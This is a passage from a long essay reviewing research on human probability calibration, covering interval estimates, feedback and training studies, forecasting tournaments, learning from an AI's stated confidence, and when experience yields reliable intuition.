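The philosophers Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern argue that narrow ranges can be reasonable because people want their answers to be informative as well as accurate. The population of the United Kingdom is certainly between 1 million and 1 billion, but nobody would find that answer useful. "Between 60 and 80 million" is more likely to be wrong but much more helpful. By the estimates they cite, people would have to make their ranges 5 to 17 times wider to be right 90% of the time. For example, a guest who expects about 10 people at a party would have to say "between 3 and 30".

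If this is right, people may have a sound sense of certainty but not report it when they give a range. Dorst and Mandelkern cite a study in which people gave ten 90% ranges and then estimated how many were correct. On average, they estimated six rather than nine. The naive sampling model doesn't readily explain this, since a person who still had the same few cases in mind should expect about nine. But Gigerenzer and colleagues found a similar gap with two-answer questions, where people can't choose a wider or narrower answer. People may become more modest when they think about a whole series of answers.

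Dorst and Mandelkern also point to the way researchers ask for a range. In another study they cite, 80% ranges contained the right answer 39% of the time when people gave the whole range at once, and 57% of the time when people set the two limits separately. They argue that people who set the limits separately have no reason to make the range narrow, because 60 million is no more informative than 50 million as an answer to "What number are you almost sure the population exceeds?" But 57% is still far below 80%. Prims and Moore also asked for the two limits separately, and their participants' 90% ranges contained the right answer at most 39% of the time. A wish to be informative therefore seems to explain only part of why people's ranges are too narrow.

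They also cite evidence that people often give ranges of similar width whatever level of confidence the researcher asks for, as if they were ignoring the percentage. In the 2003 experiment by Hansson and colleagues, however, ranges became wider as the requested probability rose from 50% to 75% to 100%, though not nearly enough.

Readers of Dorst and Mandelkern's essay objected that a habit that works in conversation is still a mistake when someone explicitly asks for a 90% range. Dorst replied that participants usually have no incentive to be calibrated, and that it is hard to give them one. Paying people whenever the truth falls inside their range would encourage absurdly wide ranges. If they were paid for being right exactly nine times out of ten, they could give nine such ranges and one that is certain to miss.

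One way round this difficulty is to give people penalty points equal to the width of their range, plus 20 times the distance by which the truth falls outside it. Raising the upper limit by one unit adds 1 point for width, but removes about 20 if the truth is higher still. This reduces the expected penalty only while the chance of a higher value is above 1 in 20, or 5%. The same applies to the lower limit, so people do best by giving an honest 90% range.

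Prims and Moore planned to reward people under a rule of this kind in their second study, which included estimates of the percentage of black dots in a picture. Many participants gave ranges that Prims and Moore called "preposterously wide", apparently because they thought they would be paid whenever the truth fell inside. People can evidently widen their ranges when they believe that only accuracy counts, but these participants made them too wide instead of too narrow, so they were still not calibrated.

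## Feedback, courses and learning from another judge

People who take quizzes seldom learn how far to trust their own confidence, because nobody tallies their answers for them. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, tallied the answers of people who stated probabilities for 200 answers in each of 11 sessions. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) reports that the questions were two-choice general knowledge, and that after each session participants saw a graph of their own calibration and discussed it with a researcher for five to ten minutes.

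Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had the same result. This pattern makes more sense if people learned one simple fact, such as "when I say 90%, I am right about 75% of the time", and then gave lower numbers. If they had been slowly learning to read their own sense of certainty, they should have kept improving. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) interpreted the training similarly, as teaching people to make simple adjustments to the probabilities they reported.

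The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others, which fits Keren's idea that people learn calibration from related items. About a third of the participants seemed to use probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks before any training. With 200 answers in a session, luck would usually move a person's hit rate by only a few percentage points, so it probably doesn't explain all of these cases. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff could not explain why these people needed no training.

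The kind of performance feedback also matters. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal had people make 55 forecasts in each of four sessions, with feedback before each of the last three. People who saw how well calibrated they had been became better calibrated. Stone and Opel report that the forecasts were about football games and that people who saw their resolution scores did not improve on any measure. Someone who sees from a calibration graph that they are right too seldom at 90% can correct this by saying 90% less often. People can't correct a poor resolution score this way, because it doesn't show which games they misjudged or why.

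### Learning the right answer each time

Outside experiments, people mostly get outcome feedback, one result at a time. In theory, this should be enough for good calibration. Kadane and Lichtenstein showed that a coherent judge who learns each outcome before making the next judgement should expect to be calibrated. Without this feedback, the judge should expect calibration only if the events are independent. Suppose a woman is 90% sure of each of her answers about the sizes of 20 African cities, but bases them all on the same outdated atlas. If the atlas is misleading, it will make many of her answers wrong. If she saw the right answer after each question, she could notice the problem early and become less confident about the rest.

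Real people don't reliably manage this. In one experiment in Baranski and Petrusic (1994), *The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments*, 20 students judged which of two lines on a screen was nearer to, or farther from, a central marker. They made 384 judgements and stated their confidence each time. After every judgement, a computer told half of the students whether they had been right.

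| | Correct answers | Average confidence | Calibration error | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 75% | 78% | 0.031 | 0.002 |
| Outcome feedback | 74% | 84% | 0.023 | 0.013 |

Calibration error was slightly lower with feedback, but the difference could easily be due to chance in such a small experiment. Feedback reliably improved resolution, which in this kind of task measures how well people's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. It therefore seems to have taught the students something about when they were likely to be right, but not how confident to be overall. On the hardest comparisons, the students who got feedback were right 59% of the time and about 82% confident.

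Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, ran much larger tests, with 610 people in one experiment and 871 in another. Participants chose the larger of two cities and stated their confidence. One group got no feedback. A second group learned the right answer after each question and their percentage correct after each block of questions. A third group also got a score for each answer and learned after each block how overconfident or underconfident they had been. Neither kind of feedback improved calibration.

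The score was a modified form of the logarithmic rule, which gives people more points the more probability they put on the right answer and penalises confident mistakes heavily. In one version of the unmodified rule, an answer given with 50% confidence scores 0. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.85 and a wrong one −2.32. At 99%, the scores are 0.99 and −5.64. Someone who is right 90% of the time will average 0.53 by saying 90%, but only 0.32 by saying 99%. People score best in the long run by stating their true confidence, but a single score depends heavily on luck, so it may not help people much with their next answer.

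Outcome feedback has worked better in other studies. Kelly and Mandel list four in which it improved calibration and one in which it didn't. In one of the four, by Du and colleagues, adding performance feedback brought no further benefit. Kelly and Mandel also cite evidence that outcome feedback can make overconfident people underconfident, or encourage hindsight bias, the feeling that one knew the answer all along. They list more successes for performance feedback, though it has also failed in some studies. Outcome feedback clearly doesn't help everyone, but *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* goes too far in describing it as ineffective, and cites only the experiments by Baranski and Petrusic and by Martin and Mandel.

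Memory may be part of the difficulty. Suppose a man has been right on only 7 of the last 10 occasions when he said 90%. This is fairly good evidence that he is overconfident, since a calibrated person would do that badly only about 7% of the time. But to notice this, he has to remember which answers he gave at 90%, and they may be scattered among dozens of others. Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because Martin and Mandel told one group how overconfident or underconfident they had been, and it made no difference. The participants in the 1980 training had a detailed graph and a personal discussion, either of which may have been more useful than a summary figure.

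### A general shift in confidence

Stone and Opel tried to separate the effect of performance feedback from that of knowing more about the subject. They showed 100 slides of artworks to 84 students who knew little about art. For each slide, the students gave the probability that the work came from the later of two periods, such as the Renaissance rather than the Middle Ages. One group then saw their calibration graphs and got a few minutes of individual advice, a second heard a half-hour lecture on art history, and a third did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged 100 new slides.

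Half the slides were hard and half were easy. The changes in average confidence below follow from Stone and Opel's figures for accuracy and overconfidence.

| Training | Slides | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in confidence (points) | Overconfidence before and after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance feedback | Hard | +2 | −6 | 19 → 11 |
| Performance feedback | Easy | +2 | −4 | 4 → −2 |
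| Art history lecture | Hard | +14 | +15 | 18 → 18 |
| Art history lecture | Easy | +7 | +14 | 4 → 11 |
| None | Hard | +2 | 0 | 19 → 17 |
| None | Easy | +5 | +2 | 5 → 2 |

Performance feedback made the students less confident about all the slides. This helped with the hard ones, where they had been very overconfident, but left them slightly underconfident about the easy ones. The lecture made students about 15 points more confident on both hard and easy slides, although their accuracy improved only half as much on the easy ones as on the hard ones. Each kind of training seems to have shifted confidence by roughly the same amount on hard slides as on easy ones.

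The evidence that performance feedback improved calibration is also weaker than it looks. On the hard slides, overconfidence fell more among students who received feedback than among those who had no training. Calibration error in the feedback group fell from 0.095 to 0.067, but this was not reliably larger than the change in the group with no training. Everyone had heard a short explanation of calibration before the first set of slides, so even that group was not completely untrained.

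The lecture is more like gaining experience in a field, so its effect may help explain why experts are often about as overconfident as novices.

### A course for intelligence analysts

Commercial courses combine several of these elements. Kelly and Mandel tested one on the 70 Canadian intelligence analysts who had been overconfident when they gave ranges for the populations of cities but underconfident when they judged statements true or false. The online course, from Hubbard Decision Research, takes three to four hours. It includes six general-knowledge practice tests, followed by the right answers and feedback on performance, and instruction in techniques for judging probability.

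In one technique, people imagine a choice between two bets. Suppose an analyst says she is 90% sure a statement is true. One bet pays $1,000 if she is right, and the other pays $1,000 if a spinning wheel stops in a section covering 90% of its face. If she prefers the wheel, 90% is too high, and she should lower it until she no longer minds which bet she gets. If she prefers to bet on the statement, she should raise it. Making a series of choices instead of picking a number directly may help people turn a sense of certainty into a probability. To give a 90% range, she applies the same test to each limit separately, with the wheel set at 95%.

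Another technique is the premortem, in which people assume their answer is wrong, think of reasons why, and then adjust it. Koriat and colleagues studied a similar method, asking people to list reasons for and against each possible answer before choosing one. They thought overconfidence comes partly from looking for reasons to support an answer already chosen.

After the course, the analysts' ranges were much better calibrated, even though the course had used questions on many subjects and the test was only about cities. But on the true-or-false statements, they became more underconfident. The analysts whose ranges improved the most were no more likely than the others to improve on the statements.

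The course worked less well than the average across both tasks suggests. Average overconfidence fell from 21 percentage points to 1, but the final figure was so close to zero because two opposite errors cancelled out. Kelly and Mandel's averages imply that the analysts' ranges were still too narrow and their confidence in the statements too low, each by more than 10 points.

Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made analysts less confident in general instead of better at judging how confident to be. This is likely because participants were warned that most people are overconfident and told to begin with extremely wide ranges, but heard much less about underconfidence. The premortem also covers only reasons an answer might be wrong.

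The experiment had no untrained control group, so some of the change could have come from taking the test a second time, but it is hard to see why retesting alone would have made the analysts so much more cautious. Analysts tend to be underconfident in their forecasts at work, so a course like this could make those forecasts worse.

### Instruction in a forecasting tournament

The best evidence for instruction comes from forecasts of real events. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people. The forecasters answered 344 questions about world events over three years, in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The researchers varied whether people received training and whether they worked in teams.

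The training gave forecasters four main pieces of advice:

- Ask how often similar events have happened in similar circumstances.
- Average several opinions, including different estimates of one's own.
- Use statistical models or Bayes's rule where they fit.
- Watch for common biases, including both overconfidence and too much caution.

An hour of this training halved overconfidence over the following year, but overconfidence averaged only about 3 percentage points across all the forecasts. Training and teamwork together reduced it to about 1 point. As forecasters learned more about a question, their confidence rose at about the same rate as their accuracy.

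The advice to look for similar events may help explain why the training worked. Quiz takers in the 1980 experiments could learn from their graphs to say "90%" less often, but the graphs did not show how likely any particular answer was to be right. A forecaster who wonders whether a prime minister will leave office this year can find out how often prime ministers do. If about one in five leaves in a typical year, 20% is a reasonable starting point, which may be higher or lower than the forecaster's first guess. The warning about excessive caution may also have prevented the kind of overcorrection that Kelly and Mandel found.

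No one can tell from the overall result which advice helped, or whether advice alone would have been enough. Kelly and Mandel describe the training as also including performance feedback, and the tournament gave people a great deal of practice with numbers. The forecasters were volunteers from professional societies, research centres, alumni associations and science blogs, so many probably already knew something about probability. For comparison, Moore and colleagues cite an earlier long-term study in which Philip Tetlock found political experts persistently overconfident. Those experts had no training in using probabilities, no reward for accuracy and no prompt, clear feedback.

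*Developing expert political judgment*, which also examines training and practice in forecasting tournaments, points out that earlier research relied heavily on poorly motivated students, brief training and a single session. The tournament avoided the last problem by following people for months. In a smaller, 11-week study, *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice had 153 business students make 52 forecasts about college football. Less than half an hour of training with the more challenging version of their app modestly reduced overconfidence. This evidence is weaker because the study was exploratory and its main analysis compared students whom the researchers matched after the fact.

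### Correcting another judge's confidence

People may find it easier to learn how far to trust someone else's confidence than their own. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI system's guess at which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that guess. Participants judged whether the guess was right, then immediately found out. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the stated confidence was their only useful clue.

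One group worked with an overconfident AI, which was right only half the time when its confidence was about 75%. Participants judged 55% of its first ten guesses correctly, little better than chance, but reached 87% by the last ten of 50. Another group had an underconfident AI and improved from 62% to 88%. In the hardest version, the AI was more likely to be right when its confidence was lower. Participants' accuracy still rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of that group failed to learn the pattern.

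Li and Steyvers modelled this learning with a simple rule. If the AI states a confidence of *c*, the person's own estimate *v* that it is right is given by

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

Here *b* is the person's general trust in the AI, and *w* is how strongly they respond to differences in its confidence. Initially, *b* averaged about 0.60 and *w* about 0.69, so people would have taken a stated 90% to mean about 89%. After each result, the person changes *b* and *w* in proportion to how far their estimate was from the truth. For example, with a learning rate of 0.1, if the AI said 90% and was wrong, *b* would fall to 0.51 and *w* to 0.49, and the person would take the next 90% to mean about 83%.

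This is outcome feedback, and it worked within 50 trials. One reason may be that the AI's confidence was a number on the screen next to the result, whereas a person's own sense of certainty is harder to pin down and compare with past occasions. The task was also unusually easy to learn, since the AI's confidence separated its right guesses from its wrong ones so well that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of all the guesses correctly. Participants also only had to answer "correct" or "wrong", so they could do well by finding the right cut-off, without knowing how likely the AI was to be right at each confidence level.

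### Learning from a cautious example

Another judge's probabilities can also serve as an example. The novices in the blood-cell experiment first studied 40 labelled pictures, then judged 100 cells, learning the true answer after each. They then judged another 100 cells and saw the predictions of an image classifier, a computer program that was right about 94% of the time. Finally, they judged new cells with no feedback or help. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* measures improvement by comparing the first 100 judgements with 120 from this last stage.

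All 300 people saw predictions from the same classifier, in one of three forms. One group of 100 saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate classifier because it had learned from human judgements and reproduced their level of certainty. Their calibration error was 0.036. Another group saw corrected probabilities, with an error of only 0.005. More than 80% of the corrected probabilities were at most 10% or at least 90%. The third group saw only the classifier's verdict on whether each cell was cancerous.

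Only the cautious probabilities improved people's calibration. The calibration error of the group that saw them fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other two groups stayed about the same. Judging by the group's average curve, when people in this group said 90%, the true frequency was about 68% before and about 77% afterwards. Their Brier score would have fallen from about 0.255 to about 0.22, which is better than the 0.25 they could have got by always saying 50%.

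The better-calibrated display probably failed because it was calibrated for a program much more accurate than the novices. High confidence is usually justified for a program that is right 94% of the time, but not for novices who are right about 70% of the time, and most of the novices were already overconfident.

The cautious group could have improved by learning which cells were hard to judge and becoming less sure about those, or by becoming less sure about everything. Suppose a novice says 90% whenever she thinks a cell is cancerous and 10% whenever she thinks it is not, and is right 70% of the time. If she switches to 70% and 30%, she will be perfectly calibrated without having learned anything about the cells. But if she learns to recognise an easy half, where she is right 85% of the time, and a hard half, where she is right 55% of the time, she can give the more informative answers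 of 85% or 15% for the easy cells and 55% or 45% for the hard ones.

To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers used each person's calibration curve to replace every stated probability with the actual frequency it corresponded to. The novice's original 90% and her later 70% would both become 70%, so this correction removes the effect of a general reduction in confidence. But if she had learned which cells were hard, her corrected probabilities would be more spread out than before, at 85%, 55%, 45% and 15%, still averaging 50%. The statistician David Blackwell showed in 1951 that when one set of calibrated probabilities is more spread out than another in this way, it is at least as useful for any decision.

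The corrected probabilities became very slightly more spread out in all three groups. The change was no larger for people who saw the classifier's probabilities than for those who saw only its verdicts, which gave no information about how hard each cell was. The researchers had not planned this test and judged the result from a graph, but two other measures support the result. Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points in every group, and the cautious group's gain in resolution was not reliably larger than the others'. People apparently copied the classifier's general level of caution without learning which cells warranted more of it.

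The experiment provides less evidence about outcome feedback, because people received feedback from the first judgement to the hundredth, and there is no earlier measurement to show whether they improved during that time. But two of the groups were still about as badly calibrated at the end, so seeing 100 right answers had not made them well calibrated. The final test was in the same session, so we don't know how long the cautious group's improvement would last.

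### Taught rules that become intuitive

Most of this training changed the numbers people gave, perhaps after some thought. Instruction can also change the answers that come to mind first. In one experiment, psychologists gave people problems such as this one. A group contains 996 businessmen and 4 firemen. One of them, chosen at random, is brave. Is he more likely to be a businessman or a fireman? There are 249 businessmen for every fireman, so he is probably a businessman unless firemen are at least 249 times as likely to be brave, but many people say he is a fireman.

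The 101 participants answered each problem twice. They had three seconds for their first answer while also remembering a pattern of crosses, which left them little chance to work anything out. They could then take as long as they liked over their second. Between two sets of problems, about half of the participants worked through three examples, each with a short explanation of why the sizes of the groups mattered. The others did the same examples without the explanation.

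| Correct answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, with explanation | 27% | 75% |
| Fast, without explanation | 40% | 46% |
| Slow, with explanation | 54% | 86% |
| Slow, without explanation | 60% | 70% |

The explanations improved people's fast answers more than their slow ones. Many who had needed time to correct a mistaken first answer now got it right immediately. A similar experiment taught people the conjunction rule, and in both experiments the improvement in fast answers lasted at least two months. This is direct evidence that a few minutes of teaching can produce a quick, effortless judgement.

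However, training on the base-rate problems did not help people with the conjunction rule or other kinds of reasoning puzzle. The problems also asked for a choice, and anyone who always picked the larger group would have got every base-rate problem right. Some participants may have learned only to pick the larger group when the description suggested the smaller one. That shortcut would mislead them if the groups were closer in size or the description more telling, for example if a group contained 60 businessmen and 40 firemen and the person chosen owned a fireman's helmet.

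## What separates the calibrated cases from the rest

Practice and feedback have made some people well calibrated but left others almost unchanged. The table below compares the main cases, though in a few of them it is debatable whether the items were related.

| Who judged | Training | Kind of answer | Related items | Feedback on outcomes | How well they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infants and apes, random draws | None | Looking or choosing | Yes | Little; contents visible beforehand | Apes beat chance; infants mixed |
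| Unschooled Maya adults | None | Choice | Yes | Little; contents visible beforehand | Reliably correct |
| Students predicting totals | None in the task | Best guess | Varied | Only what daily life had supplied | Group medians mostly near the best guess |
| People touching targets beside a penalty | Hundreds of touches | Action | Yes | Immediate, complete | Near-maximum winnings in the two-circle game |
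| Expert bridge players | Years of play, probably some study of odds | Probability | Yes | Within minutes, complete | About 5 points too low |
| Amateur bridge players | Less frequent play | Probability | Yes | Within minutes, complete | About 11 points too high |
| Weather forecasters, rain | Years of number practice | Probability | Yes | Within a day or two, complete | Well calibrated |
| Physicians, pneumonia | Medical training, little number practice | Probability | Yes | Often late or missing | Under 20% ill when they said about 88% |
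| Canadian intelligence analysts | Forecasting at work, often some statistics | Probability | Partly | Slow | Good, but underconfident |
| Students, random pairs of cities | None | Confidence, 50–100% | Yes | None during the test | Right on average |
| The same students, ordinary quiz | None | Confidence, 50–100% | No | None during the test | 14 points overconfident |
| People giving 90% ranges for an area | Little or none | Range | Partly | None | Right 20–39% of the time |
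| Novices judging blood cells | Brief instruction | Probability | Yes | Immediate, complete | Mostly still poor after 100 results |
| Football bettors in Dar es Salaam | Frequent betting | Probability | Yes | Soon after the match, complete | Much too confident |
| Tournament forecasters | Number practice, an hour's instruction for some | Probability | Partly | Complete, but sometimes slow | About 3 points overconfident |

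Of the ten groups that stated a probability or a level of confidence, five were fairly well calibrated: the expert bridge players, the weather forecasters, the analysts, the tournament forecasters and the students comparing random cities. All five judged items that were at least partly related, but so did the amateur bridge players, the physicians, the bettors and the novices, so related items may be necessary for good calibration but are not enough. Speed of feedback separates the groups even less well. The amateurs, bettors and novices all got complete results quickly, whereas the analysts often had to wait and the students got no results.

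Long practice with numbers looks like a more promising explanation. The weather forecasters and the tournament forecasters had it and did well, and no poorly calibrated group is known to have had as much. But the weather forecasters also had excellent data, and the tournament forecasters had volunteered for a forecasting contest. The groups differ in too many ways for the table to show which difference mattered.

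### A regular environment and a chance to learn it

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a 2009 paper by Kahneman and Gary Klein, gives two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, which are signs that reliably go with what happens next. The person must also have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Kahneman and Klein agreed on these conditions even though they had expected to disagree. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, while Klein had studied people such as fire commanders, who often act successfully on the first plan that comes to mind.

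Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests detected it. At first they couldn't explain how, but researchers who questioned them about particular cases identified the signs they were using, some of them new to the medical literature. A stock trader probably has no such signs to learn, because if people could use public information to predict that a share would rise, the price would already reflect it.

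A regular environment can still involve chance. Kahneman and Klein count bridge and poker as regular environments because players can learn to recognise good bets, even though some good bets lose. Their conditions therefore fit the expert bridge players as well as the weather forecasters. The conditions also help explain the physicians' errors, since a physician may see valid cues every day without learning which patients were ill.

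The same person may meet the conditions in one part of a job and not in another. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who listed professions in which researchers had found real expertise, such as livestock judging and chess, and others in which experienced people did poorly, such as stockbroking and intelligence analysis. Physicians, nurses and auditors were on both lists. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. Even weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature and rain than hail. (The Canadian analysts did much better than Shanteau's list would suggest, perhaps for the same reason.)

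However, these are conditions for skill, and a person can be calibrated without being skilled, like the forecaster who gave a 50% chance of rain every day. An irregular environment can explain why a trader's picks are no better than chance, but not why he feels sure of them.

The first condition is also hard to test. Kahneman and Klein conclude that long-term political forecasting is impossible, largely because the experts in Tetlock's study did no better than untrained newspaper readers. That may be right, but if failure is evidence of an irregular environment, few failures could count against the theory. A fairer test would measure how predictable the events are independently of the experts' performance, for example by how well a statistical model forecasts them.

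### Why confidence is a poor guide

People can't tell from how sure they feel whether the two conditions held. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt strongly that he was getting to know each candidate and could predict how well the candidate would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt no less sure about individual candidates. He called this feeling the illusion of validity.

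Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how well the pieces of information fit together, rather than on how good they are. If five neighbours repeat the same rumour, their agreement makes it more convincing, even though they may all have heard it from one person. People also cannot reliably tell whether an intuition comes from long practice or from a crude rule of thumb, because both simply come to mind.

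Kahneman's experience also suggests why performance feedback may change the probabilities people state more easily than how confident they feel. After seeing the statistics, he could have stated lower probabilities while still feeling that he knew exactly how the next candidate would turn out.

### Kind and wicked environments

Hogarth calls a learning environment "kind" if people get accurate and timely feedback. In a "wicked" environment, feedback is missing or misleading, and people can become confident in judgements that are wrong. His best-known example is an early twentieth-century physician in New York who was famous for diagnosing typhoid in its first stages. The physician felt patients' tongues with unwashed hands and predicted which of them would fall ill, and his predictions were always right because he was infecting them.

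This physician may have been well calibrated. If he said he was almost certain that a patient would develop typhoid, the patient almost certainly would. But he was wrong about the reason, and his predictions would have failed as soon as he started washing his hands. Good calibration therefore isn't guaranteed to last when conditions change.

Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, made the distinction more precise. They define an environment as kind if the cases a person learned from match the cases the person now has to judge, apart from random differences, and wicked if the two sets differ systematically. A kind environment need not be very predictable. An employer who uses a weak test of job applicants is still in a kind environment if new applicants resemble the old ones, because the employer's experience will show roughly how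 often people with a given score succeed.

This is closer to what calibration requires than the regularity that Kahneman and Klein describe. It also explains why the same experience can prepare people well for one question and badly for another. The St. Louis forecasters' experience suited forecasts for one place but not for a whole area, and the Konstanz students' experience suited random pairs of cities but not tricky quiz questions. Similarly, people who practise on problems where base rates don't matter may later ignore them when they do matter.

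### An employer who sees only the people she hires

Hogarth and colleagues use hiring to show how a learning environment can become wicked. Suppose an employer has tested 1,000 applicants over the years and hired only those with high scores. The numbers below include what would have happened if she had hired everyone, which she can't know.

| | Applicants | Would do well in the job | What the employer sees |
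|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 200 | 160 (80%) | 160 successes, 40 failures |
| Low score | 800 | 240 (30%) | Nothing |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 400 (40%) | 160 successes, 40 failures |

The employer remembers every employee perfectly and concludes that 80% of people do well in the job. This is correct for the people she hires, and if she gives each new recruit an 80% chance of success, she will be well calibrated. But if someone asks her how likely a typical applicant is to do well, she will also say 80%, when the answer is 40%. If a labour shortage forces her to hire people regardless of their scores, she will predict twice as many successes as occur.

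She also can't tell from her experience whether the test works. If 80% of the low scorers would have done well too, the test would be useless, but she would have seen the same results. Hiring another 2,000 high scorers would only make her surer of the 80%. Her hires may also do well partly because of how she treats them, such as by giving them good mentors, so the 80% may overstate how well high scorers would do elsewhere.

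To find out, she could hire 50 low scorers at random. About 15 of them would do well. Even then, she would have to combine the results correctly. If she simply added them to her earlier records, she would count 175 successes among 250 people, or 70%. To get the right answer, she has to weight each group by its share of the applicants:

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40%

### Overlooking how a sample was selected

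The psychologist Klaus Fiedler thinks mistakes like the employer's are typical. In *Beware of samples! A cognitive-ecological sampling approach to judgment biases* (2000), he argued that people cannot understand and correct for how a sample came about. According to *Metacognitive Myopia*, people are often remarkably sensitive even to complex samples, but they naively take the samples' validity for granted.

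People can reach biased judgements without any bias in how they think. Fiedler, Juslin and Denrell, in *The Theoretical Beauty and Fertility of Sampling Approaches*, give the example of people who wrongly believe that murder is more common than suicide. Newspapers report murders more often, so a reader who remembered every story equally well could make this mistake, although the usual explanation is that murders come to mind more easily.

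*Dyadic judgments based on conflicting samples* tested whether people notice an invalid sample. Pairs of participants had to agree on how often each of two lotteries won. One person in each pair had seen a valid sample, which showed how often each lottery won. The other had seen an invalid one, which showed how often a win came from each lottery. The invalid sample can mislead because it also depends on how many tickets each lottery has. If 20 of 80 tickets for lottery A win and 10 of 20 tickets for lottery B win, B's tickets are twice as likely to win, but two-thirds of the winning tickets come from A. In three experiments, participants failed to distinguish valid samples from invalid ones, and the invalid samples biased their joint estimates.

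More experience can make this kind of error worse. Fiedler (2024), in *The (Sometimes Misguided) Belief in the Law of Large Numbers*, discusses the hot-stove effect, in which people stop sampling something after a bad experience. Suppose 100 people try a restaurant where 70% of the meals are good. The 30 who get a bad first meal never return, while the 70 who get a good one keep coming until they know the true figure. The average estimate of the share of good meals is then 49% (0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 0%). If everyone had stopped after one meal, the average would have been 70%, although each person would have known very little.

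Fiedler's account fits the quiz takers and the physicians, whose treatment hides their false alarms. It also resembles the naive sampling model of ranges, in which people overlook how few cases they remember. But people sometimes notice selection. Schulze and Hertwig cite evidence that even infants attribute non-random samples to someone's deliberate choice. Selection may be easier to notice when people can watch it happen than when it happens out of sight, as with an editor's choices or an employer's own hiring policy.

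The cases in the comparison table are also a selected sample. Kahneman and Klein admit that researchers who study biases generally find errors more interesting than correct performance. Researchers who study experts probably prefer impressive experts. Half of the groups who stated their confidence did fairly well, but because of this selection, that is no evidence that half of all people would.

### What a coherent judge should expect

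According to the theorems that Kadane and Lichtenstein reviewed, a coherent judge who gets outcome feedback should always expect to be calibrated. The statistician Philip Dawid examined the same question in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982).

The error in each judgement is 1 if the event happened, or 0 if it didn't, minus the probability the forecaster gave. Before the event, she expects this error to be zero on average, whatever happened earlier, because otherwise she would have given a different probability. The errors are therefore like winnings in a fair game, and she expects their average to approach zero over many rounds. The same holds for just the occasions when she says 70%, so she expects about 70% of those events to happen.

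Without feedback, a coherent forecaster should expect to be well calibrated only if she regards the events as independent. Suppose she gives a 70% chance to each of 1,000 similar events because she thinks such events happen either 60% or 80% of the time, with both rates equally likely. For any single event, 70% is the right probability. But she should expect either about 600 or about 800 of the events to happen, so she expects to be off by about ten percentage points without knowing in which direction.

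Feedback solves this problem. If 16 of the first 20 events happen, Bayes's rule gives the 80% rate a probability of about 86%, and she should give the next event a 77% chance. If 40 of the first 50 happen, she should give the next one a chance of almost 80%.

The events she judged were not independent, because learning that one had happened would have made the others seem more likely. *Independence and Calibration in Decision Analysis* argues that people who are unsure of their own calibration will never regard any two events as independent. A judge without feedback can therefore expect to be calibrated only if she is already certain that she is, and few people answering a quiz could reasonably be that sure.

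A judge who expects to be calibrated may not be, because the theorem is about what she believes will happen, and her beliefs may be wrong. Suppose the events happen 50% of the time, but she still considers only the rates 60% and 80%. As she sees results, she will become convinced that the rate is 60%, and she will go on saying 60% however many more follow. If she had been certain of 70% from the start, no results could have changed her mind. To learn the true rate, she must start out treating it, or rates close to it, as possible.

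Real people also aren't coherent. Many of the St. Louis forecasters' probabilities for a whole area were hard to reconcile with their probabilities for single gauges. We therefore can't use the theorem to predict how real people will respond to feedback, though it does show that learning each result gives them information they need. Kadane and Lichtenstein suspected that the earlier findings of widespread overconfidence were sound, and thought that efforts to train people to be calibrated might be misplaced.

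### Can people just correct their numbers?

Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, proved that telling overconfident people to say 70% whenever they would have said 80%, or any similar rule, can't work for someone whose probabilities are coherent. Suppose that five horses each have a 20% chance of winning a race, and so an 80% chance of losing. Changing every 80% to 70% means changing every 20% to 30%, but then their chances of winning add up to 150%. The only rule of this type that always keeps the probabilities coherent is one that leaves them all unchanged.

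A correction can still improve stated probabilities if they weren't coherent, which is probably the usual case. Kadane and Fischhoff point out that calibration researchers rarely check for coherence. But the right correction depends on the questions. The hard–easy effect may arise because people start a test expecting to get about 70% right and stay close to that figure. Lowering every stated probability would then improve calibration on hard questions but worsen it on easy ones.

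Kadane and Fischhoff therefore recommend improving the judgements themselves, with prompt, unambiguous feedback and clear incentives to be honest about uncertainty.

### Amateurs, novices and other difficult cases

The amateur bridge players are hard for all of these theories to explain. They have valid cues and quick results, and they learn from the same types of deal that they later judge, so their environment seems kind as well. Kahneman and Klein say that skill also depends on talent, motivation and the type of practice. This may be true, but unless researchers measure these factors separately, the factors can be used to explain any failure after the fact.

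A more specific explanation, from Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* (2015), is that people stop improving when their practice no longer challenges them. Someone who spends thousands of hours playing tennis against beginners will not become a master. Improvement requires deliberate practice, which means working on a particular skill one hasn't yet mastered. Amateurs who play bridge for fun may never work on judging how likely a contract is to succeed. Keren did not measure how his players practised, so this remains a guess.

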